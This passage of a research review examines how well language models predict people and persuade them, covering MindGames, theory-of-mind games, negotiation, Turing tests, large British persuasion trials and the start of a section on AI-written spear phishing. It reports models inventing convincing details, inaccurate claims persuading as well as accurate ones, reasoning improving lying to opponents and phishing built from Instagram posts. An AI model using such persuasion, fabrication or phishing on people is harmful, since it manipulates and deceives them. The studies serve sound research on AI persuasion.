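Most of this evidence comes from rich countries. All the experiments in SocSci210 and in the main archive of Ashokkumar and colleagues used American participants. A model has less text to learn from about places where people publish little online, and outsiders may have written much of that text. The model might therefore predict that people in a Kenyan village will respond to an offer as American survey participants would.

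In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) had GPT-4 predict the conclusions of 319 published experiments run in everyday settings. It was right about 78% of the time overall. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, which summarises the study, it did worse on studies about gender or in non-Western countries. Accuracy was close to zero for 18% of the conclusions. Because the results were already in print, GPT-4 might be less accurate on new experiments.

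In the 62-country study, better prompts made simulated answers more realistic mainly in countries with higher internet use and less inequality. But the extra gain was only 0.6 to 2.0 points, and Li and Ji found no such pattern for treatment effects. Differences between countries explained 12–16% of the variation in the models' errors on treatment effects, compared with 1–2% for the answers themselves. A country's wealth did not reliably predict which effects the models would get wrong. The models may have lacked information about each country that has little to do with how much text it produces, or the national samples may have been unrepresentative.

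Vivalt's papers include experiments in Kenya, India and Sierra Leone, but too few to compare regions. Bickley reports that in the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, GPT-4 did broadly well across demographic groups in the United States, though it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. He expects larger problems with marginalised communities and fast-moving events. Nobody appears to have tested recent models on unpublished experiments in enough poorly documented societies to establish how well they forecast behaviour there.

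### Averages and particular people

A correct forecast of an average effect is little help in predicting how one person will behave. Suppose a training course improves performance at work by 0.2 standard deviations, and performance follows a bell curve. If we pick one person at random from those who took the course and one from those who did not, the first will perform better only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the course had no effect.

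To predict how individuals will behave, researchers build "digital twins", models that are given information about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would. The twins often resemble each other more than the real people do. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) measures this by dividing the standard deviation of the twins' answers by that of the real people's answers. A ratio of 0.5 means the twins' answers are half as spread out. Kolluri and colleagues cite research in which models also understated differences within demographic groups.

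A low average error can hide how poorly a model distinguishes between people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality questionnaire results from text those people had written. Many models achieved a low average error by keeping their predictions close to what is typical of the population. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

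The way researchers calculate a correlation can also hide a twin's failure to capture differences between people. Suppose a survey asks people how much they enjoy holidays and how much they enjoy filling in tax forms. A twin that gives the average answer to every question will match almost anyone's pattern of answers, because nearly everyone prefers holidays, but it won't help find the few people who like tax forms. To test for that, researchers have to take one question at a time and check whether the twins that score high belong to the people who score high.

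*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used this stricter measure and found a correlation about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. Detailed information about each person raised the correlation, which was 0.145 for personas built from less information and 0.080 for empty ones. An earlier study reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person.

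These studies don't show how well a current frontier model would predict someone's behavior from years of their messages instead of a questionnaire. For now, there is much stronger evidence that models can forecast how groups respond than that they can forecast how individuals will. Group forecasts are enough for a tax office deciding which of two letters will bring in more money from a million people. But someone who has to persuade one finance director needs to know how he differs from other finance directors, and would have to learn that from his past decisions or by talking to him.

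## Using knowledge of a person in a live exchange

Someone talking to a person can ask for information that an outside observer would have to predict without. Asking the right questions and using the answers well takes planning theory of mind. For example, before arguing for a purchase, an employee can ask the finance director what he has heard about the supplier and what worries him, and then decide what to tell him.

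Written tests leave out most of what a live exchange requires. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) contrasts a model taking such a test, as a "third-person observer" of a fixed story, with a model in a dialogue, which has to adapt to its partner and influence them. Someone in a dialogue also has to notice what they don't know and sometimes withhold a relevant fact.

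Ordinary persuasion experiments also don't isolate the use of knowledge about a person, because stock arguments can succeed without it. A standard speech about factory farming may persuade some listeners to become vegan even if the speaker never learns whether they care about animals, worry about the climate or have time to cook.

### Three proposals

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Jared Moore and colleagues used a game called MindGames, which they designed so that stock arguments would fail. A persuader exchanges text messages with a target, who has to choose one of three proposals. In one version the proposals concern AI policy, and each may raise, lower or leave unchanged the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these facts and wants the target to choose one particular proposal,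 while the target knows only five.

Suppose the persuader wants proposal A. The target likes safety, speed and trust equally, so a proposal gains a point for each one it raises and loses a point for each one it lowers. The target already knows that C would speed up development. It does not know that:

- A would speed up development;
- C would make the models less safe;
- B would speed up development;
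- B would increase public trust.

The other effects are all zero. The target's scores then depend on what the persuader discloses.

| The persuader discloses | A | B | C | Target chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Everything | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |
| Only the facts about A and C | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |

Moore and colleagues set up every game so that a persuader could not win by saying nothing or by revealing everything, and they varied the target's preferences. The persuader therefore has to learn those preferences before choosing what to say. Revealing only one of the two useful facts leaves options A and C tied, and the automated target in the first experiment keeps its earlier choice in a tie.

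Disclosing facts at random rarely works. Two of the nine facts are needed and two are harmful, so for n random disclosures, with repeats allowed, the probability of success is

P = (7/9)ⁿ · [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the probability of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the probability of then including both useful ones. The result is highest, at about 7.5%, with six disclosures.

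Each experiment had a revealed condition, in which the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and a hidden condition, in which the persuader had to find out.

### Results with a bot and with people

The target in the first experiment was a bot that answered truthfully when asked what it knew or liked, volunteered nothing, and responded only to facts about the proposals. In the second experiment, people played the target with values the researchers assigned, and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. In the third, people kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The language model was o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025.

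| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When the bot's mental state was hidden, o3 did no better than a persuader that disclosed facts at random. It asked fewer questions per game than people did (about 4.7 versus 6.1) and disclosed more facts (5.3 versus 2.5). In one losing game, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust. The bot disliked both, which o3 learned only when it asked several messages later.

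When the screen showed the target bot's knowledge and preferences, o3 won about two-thirds of its games, so it could work out which facts to disclose. The same information did not help people. Moore and colleagues suggest that the task requires both drawing out what the target thinks and working out which disclosures will change its choice, and that o3 is good at the second but fails at the first.

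Against human targets, o3's weakness in the hidden condition almost disappeared. It had clearly caught up with human persuaders in that condition, though its lead over them was not statistically significant in either experiment. In the second experiment, o3 won half of its hidden-condition games even though it asked only 0.4 questions per game.

The same disclosures would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of those games. One reason for the difference is that the bot kept its first choice in a tie, while a person might switch to please the persuader. People also said what they wanted to know without being asked. There is little sign that o3 or the human persuaders tricked them into bad choices. The human targets' choices, judged by the values they had been assigned, were at least as good as the bot's would have been in virtually every game, and better in 19%.

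The targets' cooperation cannot fully explain o3's success with people. If o3 had only used what people told it to choose the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the bot too. Moore and colleagues think that o3 also relied on rhetoric, including arguments that changed what people valued. It also supplied convincing details. In the third experiment, it told one target that 2% of an ocean energy project's revenue would go to restoring kelp and coral, although the game specified only whether each proposal raised, lowered or did not affect things such as marine health.

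They also suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding the conversation with information, but their own checks give this little support. When they controlled for who was persuading, longer messages were associated with less success in the second experiment, and the number of facts disclosed made no clear difference in either experiment with people.

### Whether o3 lacks the ability

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade without planning theory of mind. They think people understand beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, while o3 may only have learned associations between what someone says and what tends to persuade them. They accept that other explanations could also fit the results.

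One alternative explanation is weak planning over several steps. A persuader who knows that people differ can still argue first and ask later, and a single disclosure can ruin a game whatever the persuader learns afterwards. o3's many disclosures in the first experiment fit this explanation at least as well as they fit a missing concept of other minds.

Another possible explanation is that the bot was an unnatural partner. It did not offer relevant information or signal when it had misunderstood. People usually do both in conversation, and the text that models learn from is full of such exchanges. But human persuaders were also used to cooperative partners, and they still won 29% of the hidden games.

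The bot also used another model, GPT-4o, to recognise questions and disclosures. In a check of 74 messages against a human reader's judgement, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that contained disclosures. Both sides may have lost some games because of these misses, but they are unlikely to explain why o3 lost to people in one condition and beat them easily in the other.

The experiments with human targets have a more serious weakness, because the researchers excluded many games in which the target's first choice did not match the target's values. They dropped 182 of 413 games in the second experiment and 224 of 422 in the third. The 94% in the table comes from only 18 of an original 83 games. When Moore and colleagues put the excluded games back, o3 still beat people in the revealed condition. In the third experiment, its lead in the hidden condition became significant, but its improvement from the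 hidden to the revealed condition was no longer significant. We can be fairly confident that o3 was at least as persuasive as the paid participants, but much less sure how much it benefited from knowing a real person's values.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published MindGames results for a model newer than o3. Other studies have tested parts of the same ability in later models, which did better.

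A person has to notice her own ignorance to know that a question is worth asking. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) examined this in a text game for two teams. For example, the player might put a stapler in a bag, leave the room while others remain, and then learn that she will have to say what is in the bag. A right answer earns a point and asking a teammate loses her half a point, so she should ask, since someone may have swapped the stapler. In other rounds the teammate has to answer, and the player should tell him what is in the bag only if he is likely to be wrong.

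Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 in a game. When they had to act without writing out reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Some newer ones matched people at tracking what a teammate knew, but none did notably better than chance at recognising when they themselves lacked knowledge. When the models could reason first, the best were nearly perfect at both. The ten human participants came from online groups interested in AI alignment, and Ackerman uses their scores only to show that the game is clear and playable.

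Without reasoning, models most often failed by telling the other player what was in the container even when he already knew or was an opponent, which resembles o3's failure in MindGames. Reasoning helped most by stopping this, and it also made models better at lying to opponents. But o3 reasoned before each message in MindGames, so a lack of reasoning cannot explain its results there. Remembering that someone may have moved a stapler is also easier than working out which of a stranger's preferences matter, as MindGames requires.

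A persuader can also change beliefs without arguing, by controlling what others see. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models a simulated building and a list of beliefs to produce in its occupants. For example, a model could make an occupant named Liam wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen by letting him see it there, sending him out and then moving it. Harder tasks required the model to produce beliefs about other people's beliefs, or several beliefs at once. For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the occupants already held the desired beliefs, and asked the models questions about it.

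These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

| Model | Answered every question about the story | Produced the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Three of these models understood the situations much better than they could create them, a gap like the one SimpleToM found between stating a belief and using it. GPT-5 had no such gap and was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants. So a gap between knowing and acting in one generation of models is poor evidence about the next. But the building's occupants went wherever the model sent them and never acted on their own. The model was also given a full description of the beliefs it had to produce, so it never had to discover what anyone wanted.

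In a repeated game, a player can learn about an opponent from the opponent's choices. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a repeated game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while the employer decides whether to inspect. An employee who works for a few rounds may lead the employer to stop inspecting, and can then shirk. The employer was an algorithm that tracked the employee's choices and took into account the effect of its own choices.

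Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model earned less. All three improved when the prompt told them to predict the employer's next choice before making their own, and GPT-4.1 then did about as well as people. The same mathematical model best fitted both GPT-5's choices and people's. In this model, players consider how their own moves will change the opponent's expectations. It did not reproduce how often GPT-5 switched between working and shirking.

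Sohail and colleagues also had models and people play rock, paper, scissors against three algorithms that reasoned to different depths about the player. GPT-5 scored above the human average against all three, and its lead was largest against the most sophisticated one. The comparison favoured the models, which had a written record of the last ten rounds and no time limit, while people had to remember the rounds and choose within three seconds. Even so, GPT-5 clearly adapted to its opponents, whereas the early models in Riemer and colleagues' version of the game mostly failed to.

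### Negotiation

Bargaining requires both parts of the MindGames task, since a negotiator has to find out what the other side wants and then use that knowledge to make offers. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models bargain over deals with several terms. A good negotiator gives way on terms that matter more to the other side and gets something valuable in return. When the researchers told a model the other side's preferences, its written reasoning represented them accurately from early on, but the model did not reliably get a better deal. It often conceded terms the other side wanted without asking for enough in exchange. Opening offers influenced the final agreements more than either side's priorities did.

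Studies comparing models with people have found different results. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that people adapted to the situation and inferred their opponent's position, while four leading models started from extreme offers and stuck to fixed targets regardless of who had the stronger bargaining position. It also found that better models did not negotiate better. But *PieArena* (2026) reports that GPT-5 matched or outperformed business students on negotiation exercises, even though the students had taken a semester of instruction and been coached just before the task. GPT-5 may be a better negotiator than the models in the other study, but the exercises also differed, and negotiators in a business school case learn a good deal about their own interests in advance.

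Measures of success also vary. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) found that 216 people and several frontier models, each trading within their own groups, made similar total gains, though the models made more cautious offers. A group's total gain measures how well its members find worthwhile trades, but not whether a model could outwit a person.

In *Project Deal*, a pilot by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, Claude agents made 186 real deals for volunteers, worth just over $4,000. In a parallel experiment, the company secretly varied which model represented each person. People represented by Claude Opus 4.5 got better outcomes than people represented by the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but those with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. Since both sides used agents, the experiment doesn't show how well either model would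 have judged a human seller.

### Turing tests

A Turing test measures only whether a model can pass for a person. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reports that 284 people each completed eight rounds in Jones and Bergen's study, and that interrogators saw their chats with a person and a model side by side. GPT-4.5 passed for the person 73% of the time. A rate above 50% means that interrogators judged the model to be the human more often than they did the real person.

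*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 also passed a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026, although models have far less Finnish than English text to learn from. Speech is harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners correctly classified about 84% of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine.

Passing such a test changes only the judge's belief about whether the speaker is human. A model can succeed by keeping up a persona supplied by its prompt, without learning anything about the judge. This skill would help an impostor pass as an ordinary colleague to a stranger, but it would help less with someone who expects a particular colleague. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a version of the test in which the model has to imitate a specific individual. This version is closer to Turing's original game, in which a man tried to pass for a particular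 woman.

### From knowledge to influence

Knowing a person and influencing them do not always go together. Cosentino and colleagues' negotiators knew what the other side wanted but often failed to benefit from it, while o3 persuaded people despite asking almost nothing about them. High success rates in persuasion experiments, including the large trials discussed in the next section, are therefore weak evidence that a model understands the individuals it persuades. A model that fails to draw out what people think may still be able to influence them.

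How much a persuader needs to understand a target depends partly on the target. A finance director who says "I'm worried about the running costs" reveals the concern without being asked. One who listens in silence and checks every figure is more like the bot. Moore and colleagues expect people to be better than models like o3 at persuading such careful targets, because people can design an argument for a particular listener. They base this on a theory that people examine some messages thoroughly and judge others by surface cues. They have not tested this prediction, and it may not hold for current systems, because newer models have improved on o3 at related tasks.

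An AI agent might also not need to ask. In MindGames, o3 did best when the researchers showed it what the target knew and wanted, and it beat human persuaders in that condition in all three experiments. An agent that can read an official's email and meeting notes has some of the same advantage before the conversation starts. But the researchers gave o3 a short, accurate list, while an agent with ten years of email would have to work out for itself which old complaints still bother the official.

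## Persuasion experiments and what drives their results

Persuasion experiments measure influence, and o3's results in MindGames suggest that influence can come without insight into the listener. Researchers usually report a persuasive effect, which is how much a persuasive conversation changes people's agreement compared with a neutral one, in points on a 100-point scale.

### AI against skilled persuaders

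In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with laypeople, champion debaters and professional canvassers. They ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or a model. They prompted the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to persuade by providing information.

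The random laypeople came from an online survey platform. The selected laypeople were among the best of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy proposals and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

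| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's effect was about 13 points. Even the best human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below AI's. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to someone from one of the human groups.

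The format probably suited the models. Participants could not paste in text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply, so they had to compose every message on the spot. Canvassers' experience may also help them less in a text chat than when they talk to people at the door.

### What produced the lead

Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to make the human debaters more persuasive. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt and see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old conversation. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which was not statistically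 significant. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 points afterwards.

The researchers then slowed the AI down. Before coaching, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while a model produced 294 words in under a second. In the constrained condition, the software delayed each of the model's messages by about as long as a debater would have taken. Length was harder to control, because models followed a word limit only loosely. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day with the formula

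ℓ = (E − p·M) / (1 − p),

where E is the debaters' average message length, p is the share of the planned conversations already completed, and M is the model's average length so far. Suppose E is 51 words and a model has averaged 61 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 61) / 0.6, or about 44 words, which would bring the final average down to 51.

The estimated difference between the constrained AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6. Length and speed changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. It does rule out that the unconstrained AI won by keeping people talking, because constrained conversations had about as many turns.

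Hackenburg and colleagues think the lead came from the number of factual claims a model could fit into a conversation. Unconstrained models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and constrained ones made about 12. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The constraint also lowered participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of feeling understood.

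Accurate and inaccurate claims had similar associations with persuasion, and the total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up.

However, the number of claims does not fully explain the results. Judging from the coaching figures, the debaters went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The constrained AI made more than twice as many but persuaded people no better. When the AI went from 12 claims to 37, its effect rose by about four points. If claims worked the same way for everyone, the constrained AI should have beaten the debaters by three or four points. The debaters must have persuaded people more with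 each claim, perhaps by choosing better ones or by responding more closely to what the other person said.

### Psychology, facts or speed

Speed explains the models' lead over experts, but not all of their persuasiveness. When limited to human speed and length, the models were still about as persuasive as coached champions, who had spent about 16 paid hours preparing for these topics. Each model already had enough material, whether correct or merely plausible, to argue for any of the ten policy proposals. A model can learn such material from text without learning much about the person reading its message.

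The number of claims may matter for several reasons, which Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot separate. Each claim may persuade a little, or people may take a long list of reasons as a sign of a strong case. Most claims may also have no effect on a given listener, so that making more of them raises the chance that one will. In that case, making many claims substitutes for knowing the listener. If someone cared mainly about hospital waiting times, a persuader who didn't know this could still include that point by chance among 37 claims.

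An earlier set of experiments, published in *Science* in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested psychological techniques directly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and gave each model one of eight prompts. A basic prompt, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, had an effect of 8.3 points. A prompt to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did significantly worse than the basic prompt. So did deep canvassing, which relies on non-judgmental questions and personal stories.

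Models may know these techniques by name but use them badly, or the techniques may be weak in a short text conversation, whoever uses them. The 2026 experiments partly support the second explanation. Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the partner's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of technique.

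The *Levers* experiments also found that pushing a model to use more facts made it less accurate. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Lying did not explain its persuasiveness, though, since a large Llama model explicitly told to invent information made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

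The best evidence that a model can learn what persuades people, beyond giving them more information, comes from another part of the same work. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 recorded conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two open Llama models. The selected replies contained only about 1.15 more claims per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion, so the extra claims would account for only about a seventh of the gain.

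The predictor had therefore probably learned something else about which replies work. It learned this from thousands of people's measured changes of opinion, which ordinary text rarely records. Training a model simply to imitate the most persuasive conversations produced no significant gain. Using the predictor to choose replies added only about 0.6 points on average for commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively.

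These experiments are good evidence that models know many arguments and can deliver them quickly, but much weaker evidence that they have an expert understanding of psychology. A model may have some general sense of what people find convincing and may use it to choose facts. To isolate skill at choosing facts, researchers could give people and models the same list, let each persuader use only three facts, and compare the effects on similar listeners.

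### How much knowing the recipient adds

Personalisation means adapting a message to facts known about the recipient. It can help only if people respond differently to the same argument. Suppose one argument moves half of an audience by 10 points and the other half by 8, while a second argument does the reverse. Sending everyone the same argument moves the audience by 9 points on average. Sending each person the argument that works better on them raises the average to 10, so even perfect matching adds only one point.

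The *Levers* experiments found a smaller gain. The researchers tried three methods of personalisation, from adding information to the prompt to training models on personal data. The information included each participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it, and in some versions details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, or about 5%. No method added more than one point in any experiment. By comparison, a tenfold increase in computing power for pretraining added about 1.6 points.

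A smaller and better-known study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), seemed to show a much larger benefit. In it, 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds of a participant ending up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person without it. Setting ties aside, this means personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent about 64% of the time (1.812 / 2.812).

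The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal information to people without it, so it combines the effect of personalisation with the difference between GPT-4 and people. The effect of personalisation alone comes from comparing GPT-4 with and without the information. The paper originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, but in September 2026 an *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error. The estimated gain in the odds was 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the study cannot establish that personalisation helped. A month later, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still presented 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

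Salvi and colleagues' interval is wide enough to include a real benefit. They also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. A persuader with so little space cannot cover every likely concern, so knowing which one to address may matter more than it did in the *Levers* experiments.

Two experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) give mixed evidence that matching a short message to its reader makes it more persuasive. Participants read appeals for cancer charities, each up to 280 characters long and written by either GPT-4.5 or a person. Some appeals were matched to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were matched to a different kind of reader. Participants could split a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. In the first experiment, well-matched appeals did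 not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, participants gave an average of 13.7% of the bonus after well-matched appeals and 11.1% after generic ones. In both experiments, people found GPT-4.5's appeals less persuasive when they were matched to a different kind of reader.

Age and party may be the wrong facts for tailoring a persuasive message. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring a message to someone's demographics will not help if those demographics do not affect how the person thinks. They recommend using personality or moral values instead. This objection applies to Salvi and colleagues' study, but less to the *Levers* experiments, which gave models people's own reasons for their opinions. Few other studies have tested personalisation, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found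 only one in its review that explicitly used it.

Even a model with no advance information can adapt to what someone writes during the conversation. If a person writes "my mother waited nine hours in A&E", a "non-personalised" model can use that in its replies. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, possibly in part because it could answer people's particular objections, though conversations also leave room for more claims. The 0.43 points therefore measure the effect of receiving a short profile beforehand, and understanding the other person could have a larger effect. An agent could also learn much more from a colleague's old emails than from a short profile. These results concern opinions and small donations, and deceptive messages such as personalised phishing may work differently, as the next section discusses.

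### Agreement and action

Because people can agree with a message without acting on it, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in the fourth of their 2026 experiments. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children competed against Claude Opus 4.6. Participants talked with either a canvasser or the model, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

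Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. Participants also rated the AI higher on all seven ways a persuader might encourage giving, including emotional appeal and making a definite plan to donate. These uniform ratings are hard to interpret, because people who have just been persuaded may rate everything their partner did favourably.

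This advantage may not have the same cause as the lead in changing opinions. The researchers did not test a slower AI in the donation experiment, so nobody knows whether one would have kept the lead. They also prompted Claude differently, instructing it to explain what an individual donation would achieve.

That choice of prompt followed an earlier study of petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade 14,779 British adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to another website and entered a name and email address. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

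The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt. In the second, a prompt to provide information about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition but the worst of eight at getting people to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies. When people felt they had learned more from a conversation, their opinions changed more, but they were no more likely to sign.

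The lack of correlation is not conclusive, because all eight strategies worked fairly well for signing, which left little difference between them for any other measure to predict. The split between supporters and non-supporters is more informative. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing increased mostly among those who already did. A prompt to act may be enough for supporters, without 37 facts about nuclear weapons. If so, a model's success at getting signatures is even weaker evidence that it understands people than its success at changing their minds.

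*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes two studies in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality while it asked for donations. The changes affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on giving.

Caffier and colleagues' experiments with charity appeals suggest that a model can be somewhat better than a person at prompting action, even when it cannot write more. In the first experiment, people gave an average of 14.2% of their bonus to each appeal by GPT-4.5 and 12.7% to each appeal by graduate students and other academically trained writers in behavioural science. In the second, they gave 13.3% to the model's appeals and 10.5% to those by laypeople, who were competing for a prize. The differences are small, and none of the human writers was a professional fundraiser. But the model and the human writers had the same character limit,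 and readers saw only finished texts, so the model's speed could not have helped it.

### How long the effects last, and on whom

Most of the change in opinion disappears within months. In the *Levers* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their newer experiments, and 2,782 who had discussed policy rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations.

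| | Immediately | After 5–10 months |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders' effect | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

Only the AI's remaining effect was statistically significant. Its persistence into the following year counts against the suspicion that people had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear, because politeness would be unlikely to last that long. It is also some evidence that the effect of the AI's rapid arguments did not fade faster than that of slower human ones, as it might have if people had accepted the AI's arguments without thinking. The donation experiment had no detectable lasting effect. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI gave no more than would be expected without the conversation.

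These experiments followed up single conversations about each issue, so they do not test the effects of repeated conversations. People may talk to an AI system every day, and repetition could maintain the effect, strengthen it, or make people tired of the arguments.

The experiments also used paid participants. Outside a study, most people would probably not spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's case for a change in tax policy. The AI's lead was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). A finance director who has studied the figures is harder to impress with many new ones, and can check them before deciding.

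All the conversations were in text, without tone of voice or facial expression. The persuaders and the people they talked to were also strangers, so the human persuaders could not draw on trust they had earned. The director may change his mind after one sentence from a colleague of ten years because he knows how often she has been right. An AI assistant that worked with him every day might earn similar trust, but a single conversation with a stranger is weak evidence of how long that would take.

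## Studies of deception and social engineering

Social engineering means deceiving people into giving information, money or access. Phishing does this with messages that appear to come from a trustworthy sender, and spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient.

Two kinds of knowledge can make such a message succeed. The writer may know what moves people in general, such as authority and deadlines, which many books and training courses describe. The writer may also know facts about the target, such as the name of her current project. A profile of the recipient added little in political persuasion, but in phishing, even a writer with no insight into the recipient's mind can use a fact about her to make the sender look genuine, because she assumes that a stranger wouldn't know it.

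### Ratings of suspicion

The mildest test is to have people judge how suspicious a message looks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five language models write messages based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people. Seventy American adults then rated emails for suspicion on a five-point scale. One group saw model-written messages and the other saw real phishing emails from an industry archive. Both groups also saw harmless emails from the Enron archive. The researchers sent none of the model-written messages to the Instagram users.

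The real phishing emails averaged 4.44 and the model-written ones 2.75, slightly below the 3.11 average for the harmless emails shown with them. But both comparisons were weak. In a separate assessment, automated judges found natural English in only 51% of the real phishing emails, and a harmless work email can look odd to someone who doesn't know the people or the business it mentions.

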